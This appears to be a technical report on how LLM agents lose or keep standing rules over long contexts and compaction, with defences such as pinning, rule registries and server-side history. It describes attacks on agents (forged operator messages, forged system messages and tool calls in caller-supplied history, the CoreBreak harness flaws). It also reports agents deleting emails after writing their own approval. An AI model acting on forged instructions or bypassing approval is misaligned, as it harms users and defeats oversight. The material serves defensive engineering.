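*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that as the context grows, models follow prohibitions less reliably but keep following requirements, and attributes the difference to dilution. The study ran 4,416 trials in which 12 models investigated a simulated server fault. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and code checked the reply against all eight rules.

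Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four models. These are some of the compliance rates, with 30 trials for nearly every figure:

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
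| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5: end with a set tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Nemotron 120B: include incident number | 37% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral's drop in compliance with the ban on bullet points is far too large to be chance. But the paper's title claims more than these results support, because the decline is mostly limited to bullet points and, in Mistral, code blocks. Compliance with the other prohibitions, such as never using the word "however", stayed at 87% or above in all four models. Bullet points are a natural format for a detailed incident summary, so a prohibition may weaken mainly when it forbids what the model would otherwise do. If so, the $100 rule is at risk, because placing the order is the obvious way to finish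 the task.

Positive instructions didn't always persist either. Qwen left out the closing tag more than half the time at every depth. This fits an experiment by Mittal (2026), described by Kutomanov, in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving harder problems. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. Mittal made the task harder rather than the conversation longer, so both results can be right, but together they cast doubt on a general rule about prohibitions.

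A rival explanation for the asymmetry is that models imitate their earlier replies. When a model follows the rule to include an incident number, the number stays in the history as an example for the next reply. Following a ban on bullet points leaves nothing visible, while breaking it leaves a bulleted reply to imitate. Gamage accepts that this may help positive instructions survive but argues that it can't be the main cause, partly because Nemotron followed them unreliably. Yet in the table Nemotron's use of the incident number rose from 37% to 100% as the conversation went on, which is what accumulating examples would produce. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) notes that research from 2024 found that long contexts full of examples can weaken refusals.

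Examples don't guarantee that an agent keeps following a positive instruction. In McMillan's sessions, the odds that a function had the required comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance that starts at 80% falls to about 69% after ten more functions. One task showed no steady decline, while in another, compliance in one type of file fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for functions 16 to 23. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and calls for replication.

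Gamage also tested crowding by adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. At turn 5, this cut compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. In two other models, Gamage replaced these with slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, which reproduced 38% of the added violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. Text that resembles the task therefore seems to reduce compliance more than filler does, which is a good reason to give an agent only the tools it needs. Direct contradiction may matter less than one would expect. When McMillan added an instruction against the comment in a second file, compliance stayed at 64%.

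Gamage offers the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules, such as never disclosing credentials, but tested no security rules. The failure rates probably don't transfer to security rules. Mistral broke the bullet-point rule in 27% of trials at turn 5, when contexts averaged only about 2,600 tokens, whereas Chen's models never broke a rule that was visible in the full history. Gamage also proposes a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance falls to 50%, and estimates it at 10.6 turns for Mistral (95% interval 5.0 to 16.7). This limit is not safe for agents that make purchases, because half of all replies break the rule at that point.

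### Refusals in long contexts

Long contexts can also affect a model's trained refusals, even though these don't depend on a rule in the context and mostly survive compaction. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found in *When Refusals Fail* that refusals shift unpredictably as the context grows. In their tests, they gave agents harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

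With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only to half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

An operator can't tell from a rising refusal rate alone whether an agent has become safer or is failing at its tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals. Grok's lower refusal rate is equally hard to interpret, because by 200,000 tokens the model scored zero even on harmless tasks.

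Some refusals also came only after the agent had made one or more tool calls. These were a small share of the total but became more common as context length increased, especially for Grok. If the first tool call sends customer data to an outside address, refusing the second does not prevent the leak.

The content and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with unrelated fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, another sign that competing instructions do more harm than length. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok maintained their performance longer when the padding came before the task, which kept the task close to the end of the context. The percentages matter less than the fact that two models moved in opposite directions, because newer models have replaced all four tested and random tokens are a poor imitation of a real history.

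### Many requirements at once

Long sessions accumulate requirements as well as text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that when five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, the share of essays following every rule had fallen to zero by 80 rules. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models often broke any particular rule, because a model that independently follows each rule 95% of the time will follow all 80 in only 1.7% of essays (0.95^80). The reliability of a purchase limit depends on how often the model follows that one rule.

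*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested coding agents on building the same web service under more and more requirements about its architecture and database. All the requirements were in the first prompt, and the result does not measure agents forgetting rules, although the title seems to suggest that. Among the eight configurations that did reasonably well without the extra requirements, the share of passed test checks fell by an average of 30 percentage points when all the requirements applied.

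The agents mostly followed the requirements but wrote software that didn't work. Dente and colleagues gave a run no credit if it broke a requirement, but removing that penalty reduced the average fall only from 30 points to 28. The study is good evidence that each added rule can lower task performance, but it doesn't show that agents follow rules less closely as a conversation goes on.

Kutomanov summarises two experiments that address that question more directly. In SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% when the model had one constraint to follow and by more than 38% when it had several. In MMMT-IF (2024), repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 points. The models could therefore meet many of the requirements they had missed, but had trouble finding them when they were scattered through the dialogue.

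### Four versions of the same request

A builder can separate these causes by sending one final request in four contexts:

1. **Short:** the system message, the rule and the request.
2. **Full:** a recorded session with nothing removed, then the request.
3. **Compacted:** the same session after the harness's own compaction, then the request.
4. **Restated:** the full session, then the rule again word for word, then the request.

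*AdaPlanBench* (2026) uses a similar fourth condition, in which the agent receives the usual history plus one block listing every constraint disclosed so far.

A test of how history length affects instruction-following must keep the final request the same, because later requests are often harder. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores fell from 83% to 23% as tasks required more dependent repairs, while the typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Scores also fell among runs with similar context lengths, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

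The request should also contain everything the agent needs to act, as Chen's requests did. Otherwise an agent in the short context may place no order because it wasn't told which headset to buy, and it will look obedient. For the same reason, the test should count violations, correct completions and failures to act separately. The tools should be dummies that record calls without executing them.

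These hypothetical results show the number of violations in 100 runs of each version:

| Likely cause | Short | Full | Compacted | Restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction deleted the rule | 1 | 2 | 38 | 1 |
| The rule loses force in the long history, but the summary kept it | 1 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Both of these failures | 1 | 30 | 38 | 3 |
| Something in the history outweighs the rule | 1 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
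| The model doesn't follow the rule reliably anywhere | 34 | 36 | 37 | 33 |

The engineer should read the compacted text to confirm that the rule is missing, since a summary can also distort the task. If restating the rule helps, the engineer has good reason to repeat it in production. If it barely helps, the likely causes are later instructions that conflict with the rule and earlier violations, which may be the agent's own mistakes or forgeries. To check whether the model was imitating the violations, the engineer can replace them with compliant replies in a test copy of the history and run it again.

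Small tests can mislead, because an agent that breaks the rule in none of 20 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean runs, the limit is about 3%. The test also has to use the builder's own harness. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that models generally followed instructions less well in the coding agent OpenCode than in Claude Code, but their performance declined less over successive turns in OpenCode.

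### Whether larger context windows help

A larger window delays compaction. With a million-token window and the same 80% threshold, the office assistant would trigger compaction at the 199th supplier page instead of the 25th. If the task needs only 100 pages, compaction never runs, so the larger window solves the deletion problem for that task.

But the model then has to follow a rule buried in about 400,000 tokens, and its advertised window size is a poor predictor of whether it can. GPT-4.1-nano accepts one million tokens and Grok 4 Fast accepts two million, but Hadeliya and colleagues found severe degradation at around 100,000.

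Newer models do better on simple tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The models did quite well on several baseline tasks, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents, most models scored above 70% with 8,000 tokens of material about their environment, but average accuracy fell quickly as that material grew. The strongest models declined more slowly than the open-weight ones.

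These benchmarks measure task completion and don't test whether a model still respects a purchase limit. A builder can test this by running the four versions at several history lengths, such as 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. If violations with the full history start to rise at 200,000 tokens, the harness should compact before the history gets that long, even if the window has room for much more. This works only if compaction preserves the rule, since otherwise compacting earlier deletes the rule sooner.

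## Keeping rules in force when the context is rewritten

Rules survive compaction most reliably when they don't depend on the summary. A builder lists the standing rules, records who set each one and how long it lasts, and implements in code the rules that code can check. After every compaction, the harness inserts the remaining rules word for word and checks the result before calling the model.

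### Listing and classifying the rules

The office assistant's rules may be in its system message, configuration files, a purchasing policy that it reads through a tool, and messages from employees. Most of them probably depend only on the model's compliance. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

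The list of rules inserted word for word should be short, containing only those that limit what the agent may do. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) proposes that compression preserve every "semantic commitment", which includes any fact, decision, preference or limit that could change whether a later response is correct. That is a sensible aim for a summary, but inserting all of these word for word would rebuild much of the history that compaction was meant to shorten.

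Each rule needs an author, a scope and an expiry, which determine who may change it, where it applies and when the harness should drop it.

| Rule | Author | Scope | Ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No email outside example.com | Company | All email | When an administrator revokes it | Code in the email tool |
| Human approval for purchases over $100 | Company | All purchases | When an administrator revokes it | Code at the permission step |
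| "Don't order anything else until I've checked the budget" | Employee | Her orders in this session | When she lifts it | A hold on the buying tool, plus text |
| Keep emails short and polite | Company | All email | When an administrator revokes it | Text only |

A rule's scope matters most when a harness splits its material between several contexts. Zerhoudi and colleagues divided 200 agent configurations into parts by topic. In 40% of the configurations, at least one part contained material that a rule covered but lacked the rule. Copying each rule into every part within its scope removed the problem. The copies added 14.5% to the text on average, but nothing in the median configuration, because most configurations had no rules that applied everywhere.

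### Moving rules into code

The domain check on outgoing email works best inside the email tool, where it also covers a scheduled job or a second agent that calls the tool without going through the assistant's permission step.

Code can also enforce the employee's budget instruction, even though no function can tell whether she has checked the budget. The harness can block the session's buying tool when she gives the instruction and unblock it when she presses a button. The same method can enforce many instructions of the form "wait until I say so", including the one Yue gave OpenClaw.

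When Wang and colleagues recreated her incident, their deletion tool had no such hold, and the agent still made deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the rule was repeated after compaction. In one session, the agent wrote an approval-like statement itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. A hold on the tool would have stopped both, but a better summary would not have, because the rule was already in the agent's context.

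The rule about tone has to stay in text, but a rude email to a colleague does limited harm.

### Pinning the remaining rules

To pin these rules, the harness keeps them in a registry that the model cannot write to. After each compaction it inserts their exact wording into the context, roughly like this:

```python
def rebuild_context(session):
    rules = registry.active(session)       # drops expired rules
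    request = fit_to_window([
        session.system_message,
        summarise(session.old_messages),
        *session.recent_messages,
        *[r.text for r in rules],          # exact wording, near the end
    ])
    missing = [r.id for r in rules if r.text not in request.text]
    if missing:
        raise UnsafeContext(missing)       # do not call the model
    return request
```

The check at the end is there because `fit_to_window` may shorten the text again after the function inserts the rules.

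In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. Violations stayed at 0% under a fixed attack designed to make the summariser drop the rule. Each pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. A prompt that marked outside material as untrusted left violations at 43%, compared with 40% with no defence, because such a label cannot restore a rule that compaction has deleted.

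Violations are still possible after a result of 0%. In Chen's larger repetition, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.4%. At that rate, a company with 20,000 purchases over the limit each year would make 280 of them without approval. The purchase limit therefore belongs in code, even if the builder also pins it.

Pinning did not make the agents refuse legitimate work. Chen gave three models seven kinds of permitted request, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. They completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the full history. There were also no violations in 60 episodes where the relevant rule was surrounded by 15 irrelevant ones, so a list of moderate length seems safe.

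The position of the pinned text probably matters too. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model that could answer freely or call tools followed the rule 73% of the time when it was at the start of a 100,000-token history, and 99.7% of the time when it came after the compacted history, directly before the request. That is the best possible position, and a rule inserted only once per compaction moves away from it as new messages arrive. A harness that assembles the context for every call can put the rules near the end each time.

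### Finding rules that people type during a session

An administrator can enter the company's rules in the registry, but the system has to detect new ones that employees type. Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to process each user message as it arrives. The model checks whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If so, it records the rule in one sentence, with a short quotation as evidence. It also receives the assistant's previous message, to help it interpret phrases like "do that from now on", and the list of existing rules, to avoid recording duplicates.

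This extractor captured 90–95% of the rules across three kinds of conversation, while the summaries kept an average of 1–12%. Adding its list of rules after the summary raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. The test offered two answers, and the model chose the compliant one about half the time with no rule at all, so the 54% isn't evidence that compacted rules still worked half the time. The extractor added little processing time, taking 13 seconds for a conversation with 257 user messages, or about 0.05 seconds per message.

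The extractor was worst at catching rules about actions, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf. It recorded 88% of them on average and 83% in ordinary chats, compared with 97% of preferences. Losing rules about actions can also do the most damage. The retention figures don't count one-off instructions that the extractor wrongly records as standing rules.

Part of the reason for missed rules may be that the extractor is instructed to discard uncertain cases. One of the classifiers that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested instead treated uncertain items as rules, which protects more rules but fills the context with clutter. The office assistant would do better to ask the employee, "Should I hold all orders until you've checked the budget?" Answering takes her a few seconds, and the registry then contains wording that she has agreed to.

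The extractor should read only what trusted people typed. Otherwise it could pick up a "rule" from a supplier's web page, and the harness would preserve that rule through every compaction. Shah and Kathrotia recommend building the list from trusted user messages before any outside material enters the context. This doesn't protect against a supplier's email that an employee pastes into her own message, which is another reason to confirm new rules with her.

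#### Routing by type of content

Zerhoudi and colleagues classify everything in the agent's working material, including text that no user typed in the session, as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or past event. Their compactor keeps constraints and procedures in full, compresses beliefs and preferences, and replaces past events with placeholders. After five rounds of compaction, it had kept 96% of the safety rules, compared with 10% for Claude Code's compaction command.

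The 96% figure overstates how many rules survive, because it counts only those the classifier had labelled as rules. In a separate check against human labels, GPT-5.4-mini identified 88% of constraints. If a compactor kept 96% of those, about 84% of all the rules would survive (0.88 × 0.96), which is still far better than 10%.

Classifiers have particular trouble with rules phrased as facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "must" or "never", but it rules out certain prescriptions. For the office assistant, an equivalent might be "Finance has suspended Northgate Supplies". GPT-5.4-mini classified such statements as constraints only 62% of the time, and pattern matching never did. About half of the sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined in warnings on US drug labels were written this way. Their preferred classifier therefore ignores grammar and estimates whether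 removing an item could make some action unsafe.

Protecting rules leaves less room for everything else. When the compactor halved the text, it kept only about half of the beliefs and preferences, while simply cutting off the second half of the text preserved 75% of beliefs and 63% of preferences. An assistant might retain the purchase limit but lose the employee's preferred supplier.

### Checking the context after compaction

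Code can confirm that a pinned rule is present by searching for its exact text, and it can detect when the rules no longer fit. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested configurations so full of rules and procedures that they barely fitted into half their original length. Their compactor marked 28% of the results as unsafe instead of dropping rules. With the verifier turned off, the runs appeared perfect but had lost an average of 57% of the rules they should have kept. When a harness gets such a warning, it should allow more space, divide the task or stop rather than send the shortened rules.

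Exact matching cannot detect whether a paraphrase has weakened a rule. Shah and Kathrotia have a model judge whether the summary still upholds each rule, and ordinary code then blocks or repairs a summary that fails. They tested their checks on 120 runs with planted faults, 20 of which involved compaction. The code-only checks caught the faults in 91.7% of the runs. The 10 runs they missed all involved paraphrased rules and made up half of the compaction runs. Adding the model-based check raised the detection rate to 98.3%. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the checks, so these figures don't predict performance on real failures.

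Even when the context contains every rule, a summary can misstate the task. In the inbox experiment, a summary changed "suggest deletions" to deleting emails. The model-based check should therefore also compare the summary's next steps with the rules. An attacker's text in the history can mislead this check as well, so the harness should log the check's input and verdict.

#### Comparing the summary with the original run

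Most harnesses pause the agent while a model writes the summary. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent keep working from the full history meanwhile. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has just taken, typically two to four in the paper's tests. If the summary omits a fact the agent relied on or changes the agent's plan, the system repairs the summary before using it.

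In one example, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary included an instruction to remove them everywhere. The agent working from the full history still planned to leave the second file alone. The judge checks for this kind of mismatch.

Slipstream raised task success by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction and reduced running time by 11 to 40%. Letting the agent continue without the judge produced most of the time savings but didn't improve task success, so the improvement in success came from checking the summaries.

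The system is much less suited to protecting standing rules, a use that Chen, Pan and colleagues did not test. If the assistant is reading supplier pages when compaction happens, its next few steps won't involve the $100 limit, so nothing in them would lead the judge to reject a summary that omits it. Even in coding tasks, about 12% of ordinary errors first appeared after the steps the judge could see.

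### Choosing between the methods

The easiest improvement is a better summarising prompt, and many prompts clearly need one. A template printed in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) has headings for the task, files, commands and current state but none for rules, and it allows no text outside its format. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but when Wang and colleagues used it in recreating Yue's incident, three quarters of the sessions still lost her rule. With GPT-5.4-mini, switching from Anthropic's default prompt to OpenClaw's raised retention from 26% to 98% in research sessions but lowered it from 28% to 7% in chats that covered many topics.

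Retaining the head of the context doesn't preserve rules that appear later, but a harness can keep every user message for a while by clearing old tool results first. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison on coding tasks in which agents solved as many problems with old tool results cleared as with summaries, at lower cost.

| Method | What it preserves | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the tool | The limit itself, whatever the context contains | Engineering work for each rule | Rules that code cannot compute, and other routes to the same action |
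| System message | Rules the operator put there | The length of the rules | Rules from users, memory and tool results |
| Better summary prompt | A larger share of all rules | Almost nothing | Often more than half of them |
| Head retention | Rules in the opening messages | The length of those messages | Rules given later |
| Pinning | The exact wording of listed rules | About 47 tokens per rule | Rules that nobody listed |
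| Separate extractor | Most rules that users type | A small-model call per user message | Uncertain cases and rules from other sources |
| Routing by type | Rules from any source | A classification per item, and fewer background facts | Rules that the classifier takes for something else |
| Slipstream | What the agent needs in its next few steps | A judge, and capacity to run two processes | Rules that don't come up in those steps |

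The office assistant should rely mainly on code and pinning to keep rules in force, with an extractor to propose new ones. The other methods can help preserve the rest of the conversation.

#### What the vendors preserve

According to Chen, the documentation for LangChain's memory library and Microsoft's Agent Framework describes compaction that preserves system messages. This protection doesn't cover rules elsewhere in the conversation. When Chen ran LangChain's summarising component on a history containing such a rule, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs.

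Under Anthropic's default compaction prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce as it stood in October 2026, the summary should cover anything helpful to the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention rules. Chen also tested OpenAI's agent-building kit with a ready-made summary and found violations in 7 of 20 runs. This shows that the kit doesn't restore a missing rule, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's own compaction would have kept.

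None of these guarantees that the employee's budget instruction stays in force. Vendors also change their prompts and defaults, so a builder should repeat the checks after each upgrade.

### Who can change a rule

A forged message can lead an agent to break pinned rules, and better storage cannot fix this. When Chen added a recent message forged to look like the operator's replacement for the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. When Chen also labelled the pinned rules as the operator's and stated that nothing in the conversation could override them, the rate was 10%. With 60 episodes per condition, that is about six violations instead of ten, so it isn't clear that the label helped.

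The model cannot fully verify that a message comes from an administrator, because everything it receives is text and an attacker can copy any wording a real administrator might use. A secret password in the context wouldn't solve this, since the agent might reveal it and anyone who learned it could reuse it. A digital signature can prove who wrote a message, but checking one takes exact computation with a key, so the harness should do it.

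Rule changes need an authenticated channel separate from the chat. To raise the purchase limit from $100 to $150, an administrator signs in to a settings page, and the harness checks her identity and updates the registry. The permission check and the pinned text use the new limit from the next call. The assistant has no tool for editing the registry, and if someone announces a new limit in the chat, it directs them to the settings page. The registry also needs protection against tampering, like any other stored state.

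Such a channel protects the registry, but it doesn't stop the model from treating a forged message as genuine, because the forgery and the real rule arrive in the same context. This hardly matters for the purchase limit, since the code reads the limit from the registry. For the tone rule, the worst outcome is a rude email. The serious remaining risk comes from text-only rules that would be harmful to break. Those rules need at least partial enforcement in code or a human reviewer.

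### Revoked, conflicting and vague rules

Removing a rule from the registry doesn't remove copies from summaries, old messages and long-term memory. After the employee checks the budget and lifts her hold, the assistant may keep refusing to order because a summary still mentions the hold. The harness should insert a short notice that the rule has ended and keep it there as long as the context contains an old copy. A leftover permission is more dangerous than a leftover restriction. If a temporary $500 limit has expired but remains in a summary, only the code check reliably stops a $400 order.

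The extractor that Wang and colleagues describe only adds rules, so a builder who adopts it also needs a way to remove them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a method that records which permissions depend on which part of a user's instructions. When the user revises one part, the harness revokes only the permissions that depended on it. The method improved safety and task success for three models on two tasks.

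Conflicts between rules are best settled when a rule enters the registry, before the model has to choose. One workable policy lets employees tighten the company's rules but not loosen them. An employee can set her own spending limit at $50, but "you can spend up to $500 without asking" has no effect if the company's limit is lower. This policy also limits the harm from a planted rule, which can block work but cannot authorise anything. If two employees with equal authority disagree about a shared order, the harness should hold the order and ask them.

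Applying the stricter rule doesn't resolve every conflict. If an administrator adds "reply to every supplier within a day", the assistant cannot obey without breaking the rule against emailing outside example.com. The registry should show her the conflict so that she can permit supplier addresses or drop the new rule.

Pinning also requires a rule that somebody can state, which is why Chen excludes implicit rules. If an employee has twice replaced an expensive headset with a cheaper one, the assistant can propose the rule "choose the cheapest model that meets the specification" and pin it if she agrees. When a rule is explicit but vague, such as "don't waste money", the harness can pin the sentence and enforce a rough version in code. For example, requiring approval for any order that brings the weekly total above $250 would catch the third of three $90 orders, even though each passes the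 $100 check.

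## Checking conversation history and tool calls before execution

A registry that only administrators can edit protects the rules, but the model also acts on the rest of the conversation, which many chat applications accept from the caller. If the office assistant worked this way, the employee's browser would send the whole transcript with each new message, including everything attributed to the assistant and its tools. Anyone who could edit the request could then change what the assistant appeared to have said or done.

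### History that comes from the caller

Sending the whole transcript is convenient because the server doesn't have to store anything. According to the database company Upstash, this is the default in the AI SDK, the hosting company Vercel's kit for building chat applications. Tool calls also pass through the browser. In the flow described in Vercel's *Chatbot Tool Usage*, the server forwards every tool call there, even the ones it executes itself. When the employee sends the fortieth message of a conversation, the request contains 39 older messages. Unless the server kept its own copy or signed them, it can't tell whether they have been changed.

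*When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined chatbot plugins for websites. Some did not check whether the submitted conversation history was authentic, so a caller could alter the chatbot's earlier replies or invent new ones. All but one of these vulnerable plugins accepted forged messages in both the assistant and the system role, and the model treated the forged system messages as further instructions from the operator. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), eight of the 17 plugins in the 2025 study had this weakness, and forged history made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

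The website owners were unlikely to notice the tampering, because their dashboards showed the chatbot's original opening message even when a caller had removed or replaced it, and left out all system messages, real or forged. An owner who investigated a strange reply would have read a different transcript from the one the model received.

Rejecting only forged system messages is not enough. CopilotKit's documentation for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, also defines messages with developer and reasoning roles. Accepting only the user role is safer because it also excludes roles the builder doesn't know about.

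Microsoft's guidance for agent developers gives system messages the highest trust and treats user, assistant and tool messages as untrusted. Microsoft distrusts assistant messages because the model is an external system, and even a genuine reply can repeat something hostile that the model read. Provenance, a verifiable record of who or what produced a message, is therefore not enough to show that the message is safe to act on.

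### What the format of a tool call proves

The harness usually has good reason to run a tool call in the model's reply, because the model chose the call after receiving the operator's rules and the conversation, and any filters on the model's input and output have run.

If the same call arrives in a submitted history, none of this has to be true. A well-formed tool call shows only that its author knew the format, which is usually public. Vercel's *Storing messages* recommends that the server validate messages containing tool calls before sending them to the model. This catches malformed data, but even a strict format check can miss a forged order for four headsets, because the order can have exactly the same fields as a real one.

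In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of flaws of this kind, named CoreBreak, at the Black Hat security conference. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaws affected products from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. In each case, the harness treated data formatted like a tool call as sufficient authority to run the tool. In several cases the model never ran, so neither safety training nor a system message could have prevented the call.

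### The flaws in AgentCore, ADK and Vercel's relays

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore includes a harness that AWS runs for its customers. Their applications send it messages through the InvokeHarness interface, and it runs the tools that the model selects. But if the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness could run that tool without calling the model. According to AWS's security bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), only authenticated users could exploit the flaw, and only to run tools that the customer had configured, so a harness with no tools was not at risk. AWS now rejects tool calls that a caller puts in the final message, before they reach the code that runs tools. It applied this fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything.

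Google's flaw was in the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), in a mode for resuming runs. ADK accepted user-written events that contained function calls, its name for tool calls, and could treat those calls as instructions to run registered tools. Version 2.5.0, which Google released on July 16, rejects function calls in user-written messages.

The same release fixed a separate ADK flaw that let an attacker forge a human approval. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a public vulnerability record, covers only the approval flaw. Ingber and Ivgi said that Google issued a CVE number for this flaw because it affected the default configuration, while resumable mode is newer and off by default. A team that uses resumable mode but no approvals could therefore decide the record doesn't apply and skip an upgrade it needs.

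Vercel's flaws were in two packages that connect the coding agents Codex and OpenCode to other software. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host machine, and a relay passes its tool requests to the host. The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. That path doesn't prove which program is running or that the model made the request. Malicious code in the sandbox could use the relay to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services.

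Vercel fixed both packages in the same way, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026). It removed the path check, and the relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool name and input in an event observed from the model.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed first | Missing check | Repair |
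|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | An account that could call the harness | Whether the model produced the final tool call | Reject tool calls from callers |
| ADK resumable mode | A way to submit user-authored events to an application using this mode | Whether the model or a user wrote the function call | Reject function calls in user-authored messages |
| Vercel relays | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one host tool | Whether the model had requested this exact call | One-time authorisation tied to a model event |

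The AgentCore flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and Vercel's flaws each score 6.3. Wysopal (2026), in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, attributes Vercel's lower scores partly to the requirement that the attacker already have code inside the sandbox. But an attacker can meet that requirement with a malicious package, since coding agents routinely install packages written by strangers.

None of the advisories reports an attack on a live system, but this is weak reassurance because The Hacker News found that the advisories and CVE records don't address the question. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) shows that the AgentCore flaw was not in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* (2026) claims real-world exploitation of CVE-2026-64650, but it gives no source and the official record contains no such claim,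 so the claim deserves little weight until someone documents an incident.

The public records also contain errors that could mislead a team deciding what to upgrade. The description of CVE-2026-64650 names the OpenCode package, although the flaw is in the Codex package. The record for CVE-2026-64651 gives two different fixed versions. The Hacker News checked both records against the original GitHub advisories, and the safe versions are 1.0.29 or later for Codex and 1.0.28 or later for OpenCode.

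### The disagreement over Strands

Strands Agents is AWS's open-source kit for building agents, and Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness runs on it. The kit's Python version has a similar shortcut. If the latest message contains a tool call, the kit runs the tool without calling the model. The shortcut is deliberate, and the release notes list it as a new feature. A change proposed in April 2026 would have removed it, but the project closed the proposal in June without merging it. The Hacker News found that the shortcut was still in the main code on August 5.

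Ingber and Ivgi say AWS told them that customers are responsible for this behaviour under its shared-responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and the people who build on its products. AWS changed the documentation but not the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns developers that whoever writes a tool call at the end of the message history chooses both the tool and its arguments, and tells them to build the history from their own application.

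AWS's position is defensible. A software library cannot determine whether the messages it receives came from a private database or a stranger's browser, but the developer can find out. An application that stores its own history and loads it back is exposed only if someone alters the store. AWS also operates AgentCore and did there what it asks of its customers, so the service now rejects tool calls from callers.

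But the default is risky. Most developers would expect an agent to consult its model before running a tool, and those who haven't read the warning have no reason to look for this exception. Just above the shortcut, the code has a narrower branch that restores a tool call the agent itself stored before an interruption, so resuming interrupted work doesn't seem to require the shortcut. Some applications may depend on it for other reasons, and removing it would break them. Making it an option that is off by default would probably protect everyone else with little downside.

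Leaving this duty to developers also makes the problem hard to find. Wysopal points out that a software inventory can show that an application contains Strands, and a dependency scanner can look for advisories about particular versions, but neither shows whether callers can influence the history. There is no patched version to upgrade to. Someone has to trace where the application gets its messages.

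AWS provides a function that strips tool calls from the end of the conversation history, for Python applications that must accept history from callers. The function repeats until the last message contains no tool calls, since removing one message can leave another with a tool call at the end. This prevents direct execution of those calls, but forged text and tool results elsewhere in the history still reach the model.

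A forged result could, for example, give the headset price as $20 instead of $35. The model would calculate $80 for four headsets and treat the order as not needing approval. The permission check would still hold the order, since it uses the catalogue price, but the employee might receive a wrong quote.

### Checking a request step by step

The vendors' fixes all stop the harness from relying on format alone. A builder can apply the same principle from the moment a request arrives.

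1. **Keep the history on the server.** The browser sends only a session identifier and the new message, an arrangement covered in Vercel's *Chatbot message persistence*. The harness loads everything else from its own store, after checking that the session belongs to the employee who has signed in.

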